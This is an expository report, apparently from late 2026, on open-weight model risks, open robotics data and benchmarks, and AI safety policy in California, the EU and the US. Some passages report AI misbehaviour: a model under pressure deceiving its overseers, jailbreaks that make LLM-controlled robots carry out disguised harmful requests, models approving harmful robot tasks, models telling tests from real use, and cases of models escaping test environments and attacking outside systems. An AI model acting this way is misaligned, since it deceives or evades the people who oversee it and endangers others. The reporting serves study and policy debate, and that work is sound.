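Some of these findings hold across a wide range of model sizes. Preference training weakened refusals in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Filtering had more effect on larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same for language models, one with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and the other up to 5 billion.

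The trend with model size is less clear for durability. Recovery took more computation in larger protein models, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly as models grew. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models.

Frontier models also differ in ways that probably make filtering less effective. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as Olmo 3. A filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents will let through roughly ten times as many from a collection ten times as large. Frontier models are better at using search tools and combining facts from different sources, so they may work around a gap in their knowledge. The study could not measure either ability because its models had no chat training and were not given long tasks.

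Small test models can also be unrepresentative. Researchers often build "model organisms", which they deliberately train to have a particular flaw, to see whether interpretability tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results depend strongly on how the researchers trained the model and generated its data. Regenerating the data for one model made the flaw harder to detect and changed which training methods left the clearest traces. Behaviours that arose by accident, such as Olmo's weakened refusals, are therefore a more realistic test than planted ones.

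The methods probably carry over to frontier companies' models better than the numbers do. A frontier company could compare its own checkpoints and search its own preference data as Goodfire did with Ai2's, but outsiders can't check whether it has. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

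### The dispute over releasing weights

Opponents of releasing powerful models stress that a developer cannot reverse the decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and correct or withdraw it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says that for published weights there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Users can also alter the model, so safeguards that work at release may not last.

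Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant question is marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. A model that repeats what a search engine would find may sound alarming but add very little. They also list benefits that a ban would sacrifice, including innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of power. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

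1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found in 2024 that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models. They did not conclude that the risk was always low.

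The 2026 experiments support the opponents on safeguards. Filtering is the most durable protection that researchers have tested at scale, and someone with suitable data can still defeat it for less than $100. But these experiments measure test scores, not whether anyone could cause harm they couldn't cause before, so there is still no direct evidence for the fourth step.

Open-weight models have also become far more capable since 2024. In 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology and chemistry with ChatGPT Agent. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which came out after both of those systems. A general score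 does not measure biological skill, and both companies acted out of caution rather than on a finding of danger. Still, people can now download models about as capable overall as ones that companies thought needed special protection.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model. That is a good argument about looking up facts, but a weaker one about models that can carry out long technical tasks, because they supply labour and skill as well as information. The clearest case is cybersecurity, where open-weight models were only six or seven months behind closed ones in October 2026.

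The choice of baseline can also make marginal risk look smaller than it is. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10% easier than the last. Each release would look like a minor change, but after five releases the attack would be 61% easier. Comparing each model only with its predecessor hides this growth, but comparing it with a world without any open models overstates its effect by including risks that would remain if it were withheld.

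The marginal-risk argument for release is therefore strong for models like Olmo and Pythia, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model could already download a more capable one. It is much weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no open model could do before. The research benefits also favor releasing models like Olmo and Pythia, because most of the studies described here needed training data or checkpoints from fairly small models. Companies usually withhold these materials even when they publish the weights of large models. Large open-weight models also have some research value, since Bhalla and colleagues needed a 70-billion-parameter Llama to show that their finding about refusals held at that size.

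Publishing a model's data carries risks of its own. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out. Their experiments suggest that developers who plan to release weights should test the finished model and also assess what it could do after further training and with access to outside information, because users will be able to provide both.

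## Shared robot data, models and tests

Ai2 could build Olmo 3 from a public archive of web pages, but no similar archive exists for robots. Someone usually has to produce the data by teleoperation, which means steering a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A university laboratory with a few robots cannot by itself collect as much data as Google used for RT-1, an early robot model. According to Developments Today's *The Data Problem in Robotics*, human operators spent 17 months recording 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1.

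Laboratories also need to share tests, because a success rate measured in only one laboratory may not hold elsewhere. A robot policy, which is a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, may work in one room and fail in the next because the light, the camera angle or the gripper is different. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that a small policy called ACT succeeded in 48.3% of trials when the objects were where it had learned to expect them, 17.8% when the same objects were in new places, and 5.5% when the objects were new too.

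### Open X-Embodiment and DROID

Google DeepMind and more than 30 academic laboratories released Open X-Embodiment in 2023. It combined existing datasets into a collection of more than a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Each demonstration is a series of time steps, and each step includes one or more camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and the command it received. A demonstration usually also has an instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate".

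To train one model on all these robots, the organisers chose one camera view from each dataset and reduced every command to seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. They did not align the directions across robots, so the same seven numbers could move two robots differently. The model had to infer from the image which robot it was controlling.

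Pooling data helped most in laboratories that had little of their own, where a small model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories that already had plenty of data, the small model gained nothing from the other robots' data, and only RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters, did better. RT-2-X was also about three times as successful as its predecessor at skills that appeared only in another robot's data. Google released the small model but not RT-2-X's weights.

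The 13 institutions behind DROID (2024) all built the same robot, which avoided the problem of mismatched robots. It has a Franka arm, a two-finger gripper, and cameras on the wrist and beside the table. The table has wheels so that researchers can move it between rooms. The institutions recorded about 76,000 demonstrations totaling about 350 hours, or about 17 seconds each.

Open X-Embodiment and DROID both need cleaning. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team prepared data for Ai2's newest robot model, reports that the datasets in Open X-Embodiment varied widely in quality and in how they recorded commands. One of them had only 104 different instructions for 39,350 demonstrations. Many DROID recordings contained pauses or failed attempts. The team also used hobbyists' recordings, some of which had labels such as "lerobot_test" instead of instructions.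 The team kept 74,604 DROID demonstrations and had a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, write new instructions. This increased the number of distinct instructions across its robot data from 71,121 to 146,485.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to produce robot commands. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions released OpenVLA, the first widely used open example, in 2024. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment.

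OpenVLA generates movements in much the same way as a language model generates words. It divides the range of each of the seven numbers that describe a movement into 256 steps and gives each step its own token. If one number covers sideways movements from −5 to +5 centimetres, each step is about 0.4 millimetres wide. The model takes an image and an instruction and produces seven tokens, the robot moves, and the process repeats with a new image. On its release OpenVLA outperformed the much larger RT-2-X, but producing every movement token by token is slow.

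MolmoAct 2, from May 2026, plans one second of movement at a time, which is 15 commands for the DROID arm and 30 for Ai2's own two-armed robot. To fit different robots into one format, Fang and colleagues rescale the numbers in each command and pad each command to 32 numbers, leaving the padding out of the training score. They also add a line of text that gives the robot's name and whether the commands are joint angles or hand movements, so the model no longer has to infer this from the image, as was necessary with Open X-Embodiment.

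Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict movements as tokens, using a compressed code for each second of motion. The team then attaches a second network, the action expert, which produces smooth movements directly. It learns by a method called flow matching. Let a be the correct movement from a demonstration, ε a set of random numbers, and t a point between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the two:

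xₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta

The action expert receives the mixture and must predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct movement. If the correct value for one joint is 0.8 and the random number is −0.4, the direction is 1.2. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.2, and following the direction for the remaining half adds 0.6, which gives 0.8. In use, the expert has no demonstration to copy, so it starts from random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps, guided by the camera images and the instruction.

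A version called MolmoAct2-Think also estimates how far away things are before the robot moves. It divides the image into a 10-by-10 grid and updates its distance estimates only for the squares that have changed, which saves time when most of the scene is still.

Pretraining, attaching the action expert and adapting the model to the two-armed robot took about 10,400 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what Olmo 3's larger reasoning model needed. That total excludes training the underlying vision-language model, but it suggests that a shortage of demonstrations limits academic robotics more than a shortage of computing power does.

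### How often MolmoAct 2 succeeds

| Test | Trials | MolmoAct 2 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulation), after training on its tasks | 2,000 | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| MolmoBot benchmark (simulation), no extra training | 1,000 per task | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| Real Franka arm, no extra training | 75 | 87.1% | 48.4% |
| Real low-cost arm (SO-100), no extra training | 75 | 56.7% | 45.3% |
| Real two-armed robot, after training on each task | 400 | 50.1% | About 35% |

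*Average scores from Fang and colleagues. The tests on the Franka and SO-100 arms gave partial credit for near-successes.*

The success rate for the same family of models ranges from one in five to almost 100%, depending on the test. Scores on LIBERO are close to the maximum. The 87.1% comes from five simple tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, though with unfamiliar objects and rooms and a randomly placed camera. The two-armed robot had harder tasks, such as preparing a pipette and making popcorn.

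Each task on the Franka arm had only 15 trials. A result of 13 successes, for example, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the averages across tasks are more reliable than the results for single tasks. MolmoAct 2's lead on the Franka arm is too large to be luck, but its developers ran the tests and trained one of the competing models. That model succeeded 90% of the time at putting a block in a box, compared with 33% for MolmoAct 2.

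MolmoAct 2 still struggles when objects are in unfamiliar positions. In another test on the two-armed robot, its average fell to 26% when the researchers put objects outside the area covered in training, compared with 62% when they changed the lighting.

OpenVLA is now out of date. It scored 13.0% on four household tasks in the 2025 benchmarking study, against 72.3% for π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. But the best rival on Ai2's two-armed robot was OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 version in which some of the same researchers improved how OpenVLA learns new tasks. Because the model is public, outsiders such as Ai2 can train it on their own tasks and test it. In December, Wiggers (2026) announced in *Molmo 3* a successor to the vision-language model that MolmoAct 2 is built on, which interprets three-dimensional scenes better.

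### ToyBlocks

Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, released in November 2026, is a simulation simple enough for researchers to distinguish the causes of a robot's failure, which a success rate alone doesn't show. A robot that builds the wrong tower may have misunderstood the instruction, overlooked a block or dropped one. The simulation contains one robot arm and a table of blocks with letters and pictures on their sides. Researchers can change the training data or the starting arrangement and run the test again.

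A planning program produces the demonstrations without teleoperation. It uses the exact position of every block to plan a sequence of actions, such as flipping and stacking, and carries them out in the simulation. Hundreds of plans can run at once on one GPU, up to 24 times as fast as a real arm. Ai2 released nearly 1,600 hours of these demonstrations, more than four times as much as DROID. But Park (2026) points out in *ToyBlocks* that the public dataset includes only successes. Difficult starting positions are therefore underrepresented, and a policy trained on the dataset gets no examples of a robot recovering from a mistake.

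WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes the first experiments. Ai2 trained three policies, including MolmoAct 2, with blocks on the left of the table and tested them on the right, or trained them on stacks of two and five blocks and tested them on stacks of three and four. The policies did badly, even though all three had already been trained on large datasets. This agrees with the results on the two-armed robot and makes it less likely that those results were specific to one laboratory.

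Policies trained only in ToyBlocks carried out single actions on a real arm in 81% of trials, about the same as the 80% they managed in simulation. Whole tasks were harder. With one model choosing the actions and another moving the arm, the robot spelled the right word in 15 of 30 trials, even with every letter upright and visible. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Errors add up over several actions. Stacking three blocks takes at least four, and if each works 81% of the time, all four work only 43% of the time.

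Ai2 has also tried simulation with a much wider range of objects. *MolmoBot* (2026) describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with more than 11,000 objects. The MolmoBot policy learned entirely from simulation and came second on the real Franka arm, with 48.4% to MolmoAct 2's 87.1%. Simulation can evidently replace a good deal of teleoperation, but real demonstrations still seem worth collecting.

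### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot policies in roughly the way Chatbot Arena compared chatbots. An evaluator with a DROID robot asks a central server for two policies and isn't told which they are. The evaluator sets out some objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which one they preferred and explain why. The next evaluator can choose a different task.

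The policies run on their owners' computers and send commands over the internet, so a company can enter one without sharing its weights. For each comparison evaluators run, they get one comparison for their own policy. The team turns the preferences into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, adding terms for task difficulty because a task that both policies always fail doesn't show which is better.

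In the first round, evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the results, they also ran the other five policies on every task, which made 4,284 runs in all, and ranked the policies by average progress. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this one than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

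That comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the fuller ranking included the runs from RoboArena's own ranking and used the same tasks, rooms and evaluators, while the conventional test used different tasks. Testing whether the ranking predicts results at a university that had taken no part would be a harder check. Still, a few dozen runs on a fixed set of tasks is a weak basis for ranking policies meant to work anywhere.

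Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one because it moved more quickly or confidently. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. They have not tested what a dishonest evaluator could do.

Companies now compete for the top of the leaderboard. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Spirit AI, a Chinese start-up, said its model was the first from China to reach first place. A larger project, RoboColosseum, plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in partnership with Hugging Face and to publish every run, including the failures that ToyBlocks leaves out, according to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026).

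### General language models as robot controllers

In late 2026 general language models became the strongest competition for dedicated robot policies. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks. Across the tasks in five benchmarks, the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of them in August and on 43% by November. Playground, which offers to evaluate companies' models, says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

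In an October test in simulation, four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did better than dedicated policies at following instructions and judging space, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. All four did worse than a dedicated policy at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

Ai2's trial with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on how the robot's actions are described to it. The model solved all 30 simple stacking puzzles. On a harder test, it had to find letters and spell a word, or report that a letter was missing. It got 24% right with the standard descriptions of the robot's actions, 36% with an expert's and 63% with descriptions it wrote itself.

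Other testers now let the models practise first. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model tries a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

### Physical hazards and harmful instructions

A robot can hurt someone by accident while doing a harmless job, for instance by swinging its arm into a person or dropping a pan. It can also cause harm by correctly following a harmful instruction. Better control reduces the danger of accidents, but it makes a robot that obeys harmful instructions more dangerous.

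Standard benchmarks measure little of either. Before a new policy joins RoboArena, a trained evaluator runs it in a test environment, ready to step in, but this check is meant to protect the robot. RoboEval, one of MolmoAct 2's simulated tests, counts slips and collisions between parts of the robot and measures how jerkily it moves. These measures are relevant to accidents, but none involves a person. On the real Franka arm, MolmoAct 2 scored 93.3% at putting a knife in a box, but the score does not measure how safely it carried the knife.

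Fang and colleagues set out to answer eight questions, none of which concerns harmful instructions. Every demonstration in their version of DROID shows a robot successfully following instructions, so a model trained on these demonstrations has no examples of instructions it should decline.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked several language models how a robot should treat different people and whether certain tasks, including harmful ones, were acceptable for it to carry out. Some answers labelled "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. Models also rated taking away a person's mobility aid as acceptable, and one did the same for using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

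The models answered in text and no robot moved, so the study shows poor judgement rather than an ability to cause harm. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the study's question matters more now that general language models lead an index of robot control.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested attacks under more realistic conditions. They used another language model to write prompts that bypassed the safeguards of three systems, including a commercial robot dog, and the attacks often succeeded in every trial. A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may therefore still carry out a disguised one. A shared benchmark would need to test both kinds of request and report separately how often the robot could have completed the task, because a robot that failed for lack of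 skill would otherwise look safe.

### Company data and closed models

Companies have far more robot data than universities do. The three main robot datasets used for MolmoAct 2 total about 1,230 hours. Ai2 recorded 720 of those hours in two months, on equipment costing less than $6,000 per robot station. Physical Intelligence said in 2024 that it had trained π0 on about 10,000 hours, and another company, Generalist AI, reported 270,000 hours in November 2025. Hours are a rough measure, because a model may learn less from a thousand hours of folding the same shirt than from DROID's short recordings in hundreds of different places.

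Fang and colleagues complain that the leading robot models are closed, and that the few companies that publish weights withhold the data. Physical Intelligence, one of those few, makes π0.5, which scored 45.2% on the Franka arm, compared with 87.1% for MolmoAct 2. A model with open data can therefore beat an older company model on at least some tasks. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison with models that companies do not release.

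Some of the people who built the shared resources work both at universities and at companies. Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford co-wrote the papers on Open X-Embodiment, DROID, OpenVLA and RoboArena. In 2024 they helped found the robotics company Physical Intelligence while keeping their university posts. Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta of CMU founded another robotics company, Skild AI, in 2023.

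These ties have given universities useful models, since some of the seven policies in RoboArena's first round were built on π0. They also create a conflict of interest, because two of the company's founders helped design the test and a version of π0 performed best. Blind trials keep the evaluators from favouring it, but the choice of robot, rules and policies could still do so.

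## How research reaches laws and government policy

Companies can ignore a benchmark score or an outside assessment unless a law or contract requires them to act on it. University and nonprofit researchers bring their work to governments by reviewing evidence, drafting rules, testifying, helping to set technical standards, taking government jobs and testing models for public institutes.

### Standards, staff and public testing

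Technical standards are usually voluntary, but laws can refer to them. In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* listed new guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, added guidelines on preventing misuse. Universities, nonprofits and companies belonged to the institute's consortium. A California law now requires the largest developers to explain how they use national and international standards, which gives such guidance some legal weight.

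Researchers who take government jobs bring knowledge that officials often lack. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, was a senior adviser there.

Public institutes also test models themselves. In May 2026, the US government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate new models before release, under agreements renegotiated from the Biden era, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, leads the testing.

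Outside groups sometimes supply these institutes and summits with experiments. For the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it worked for. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, cited the accompanying paper in a statement to a US Senate forum. His citation is good evidence that lawmakers received the result, but not that it changed their decisions.

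### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

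Academics were divided over the bill. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, argued that it would damage university research and open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models used in dangerous settings and give the public false confidence.

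Newsom then asked Li to lead an expert group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank unconnected to Carnegie Mellon. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It argued for disclosure and outside checks before the harm from AI was certain, citing the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies that hid known harms from the public.

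Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

| What the expert report recommended | What SB 53 requires | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data, safety and security practices, tests and effects on users | Large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Training data and effects on users |
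| Outside risk assessment, with legal protection for the researchers | Large developers say how far outside evaluators took part | Any duty to use evaluators, and the legal protection |
| Protection for whistleblowers, including those who report dangers that break no law | Protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks | Contractors and most other employees |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Developers report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Less severe harms; the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary |
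| Thresholds that combine several measures and can change | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year; yearly advice on updating the definitions | Any measure of how many people a model affects |

The report almost certainly influenced the law. SB 53's opening findings cite the expert group, and Wiener added most of the disclosure rules in July 2025, weeks after the final report. But the whistleblower clauses were in the bill before the group published a draft, and SB 1047 had already included safety plans and incident reports. The group probably did more to make these ideas acceptable to the governor than to invent them. Newsom's complaint about thresholds had limited effect, since the new law's thresholds still rely on computing power.

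The biggest loss from SB 53 was a clause requiring large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, which legislators removed before the final vote. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law's heaviest duties begin.

### California's return to mandatory testing

In 2026 California revived two main ideas from SB 1047. In September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

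Newsom also ordered a review of the state's safety laws. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers, three of them professors: Reich, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. In 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a scheme much like SB 813. Under their scheme, governments would set the goals and license private bodies to check whether companies met them.

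The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which go further than SB 1047 in several respects. All AI companies would have to meet baseline standards set by the state. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

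Experts drafted these proposals with state officials, but recent incidents probably did more than research to make them politically possible. The governor's office justifies the proposals by citing dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The proposals are still only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

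### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. In 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the code. Nuria Oliver, who directs a research institute in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, led the work on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the work on risk assessment, and Bengio led the work on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on company governance. The vice-chairs included researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

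Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others could comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Several commitments changed along the way:

- The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft made it optional. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.
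- The second draft added performance indicators for measuring compliance, and the third removed most of them.
- The third draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out about copyrighted material in datasets they got from others. The final version does not.

The code kept a stronger role for outside evaluators than SB 53 did. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

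Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Its complaint has some merit on outside evaluation, because the Act requires developers to test such models but lets them do so internally. But the code is voluntary, which weakens the complaint. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow Europe's development of AI.

Civil society groups made nearly the opposite criticism, objecting to the weaker treatment of discrimination and other fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had far less access. Authors' and publishers' groups said the copyright chapter failed to protect their work. Academics drafted the code, but it would have achieved little if no major company had signed it, so the companies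 had leverage that campaigners lacked.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, at the 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD commented on drafts, but the writers made the final decisions about the content. The report sets out evidence and policy options without recommending any, which makes it easier for governments that disagree on regulation to support. *Time* reported that the United States nevertheless withheld its backing from the 2026 edition.

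According to the 2026 edition, AI had improved most at mathematics, programming and working autonomously, but still failed at some simple tasks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary.

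The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. The report's own timing illustrates the problem, because the 2026 edition came out before that year's attacks by AI agents on outside systems. The writers had published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up.

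The evidence that policymakers use the International AI Safety Report is mostly citations, and no major law clearly depends on one of its findings. The California expert report drew on the 2025 edition, so some of that edition's content reached California policymakers through people who later influenced SB 53. Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, also worked on the EU code, so the report's influence there is hard to separate from his own.

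### Evaluators in Washington

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems made outside evaluation a national issue in the United States. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September 2026 and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Hawley demanded internal communications about the attack and complained about how little OpenAI had given the outside investigators.

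The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
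2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Under this arrangement, the outside auditor reports to the company's board, not to a regulator. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord mentions possible future laws but commits no one to them.

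The day after the signing, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn testified to Hawley's subcommittee that AI abilities were advancing faster than alignment methods. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites a task in which Claude made the code for training a small model three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures are good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they provide little evidence about whether the models are misaligned.

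| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside audits under the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Voluntary, on terms OpenAI negotiates |
| Federal testing before release | By agreement with individual companies |
| Disclosure and incident reports under SB 53 | Required by California law |
| Independent testing throughout a model's development | Recommended in California, not yet law |

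Officials also disagree about who should evaluate AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some in the White House consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Critics point to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that the investigation had ended before Christiano joined the board.

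That addresses the charge of a financial conflict better than the charge of a closed social circle. But contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for paying clients, have conflicts of their own. Published conditions for each assessment, like those the AI Evaluator Forum has drawn up, would help more than searching for evaluators with no connections.

### Disagreement among researchers

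Researchers who agree that AI could transform society still disagree about whether governments should limit its development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit to study how institutions can adapt. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. They argue that resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and should become central. They think some of the industry's strongest critics focus too heavily on slowing progress because these critics, like the industry, wrongly assume that a superintelligent system could overcome every practical obstacle.

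Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants the government to intervene in AI development itself. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), given at the same hearing as Hobbhahn's, he forecasts an even chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggests cutting that share to about 10%. This would free four-fifths of the computing power now used for this research for safety work and serving customers.

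Others favour a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, the founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, signed a statement calling for one to last until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be built safely and strong public support for building them.

Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, found substantial agreement on near-term policy between Kokotajlo's camp and their own. Kokotajlo's first request to the Senate was for more transparency, after OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and spend just six days on its premises. Researchers who prefer resilience to limits on development do not necessarily oppose regulation. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair for the EU code.

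They differ most over how soon AI could automate AI research, and what would follow. If that happens within a few years, models could become far more powerful before hospitals, courts and security agencies could adapt. Efforts to build resilience would then come too late, and a cap like the one proposed in California would make more sense. If progress in the laboratory takes much longer to change the outside world, a cap would delay benefits for a smaller gain in safety. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, in which case restricting a few American companies would provide only limited extra time to adapt.

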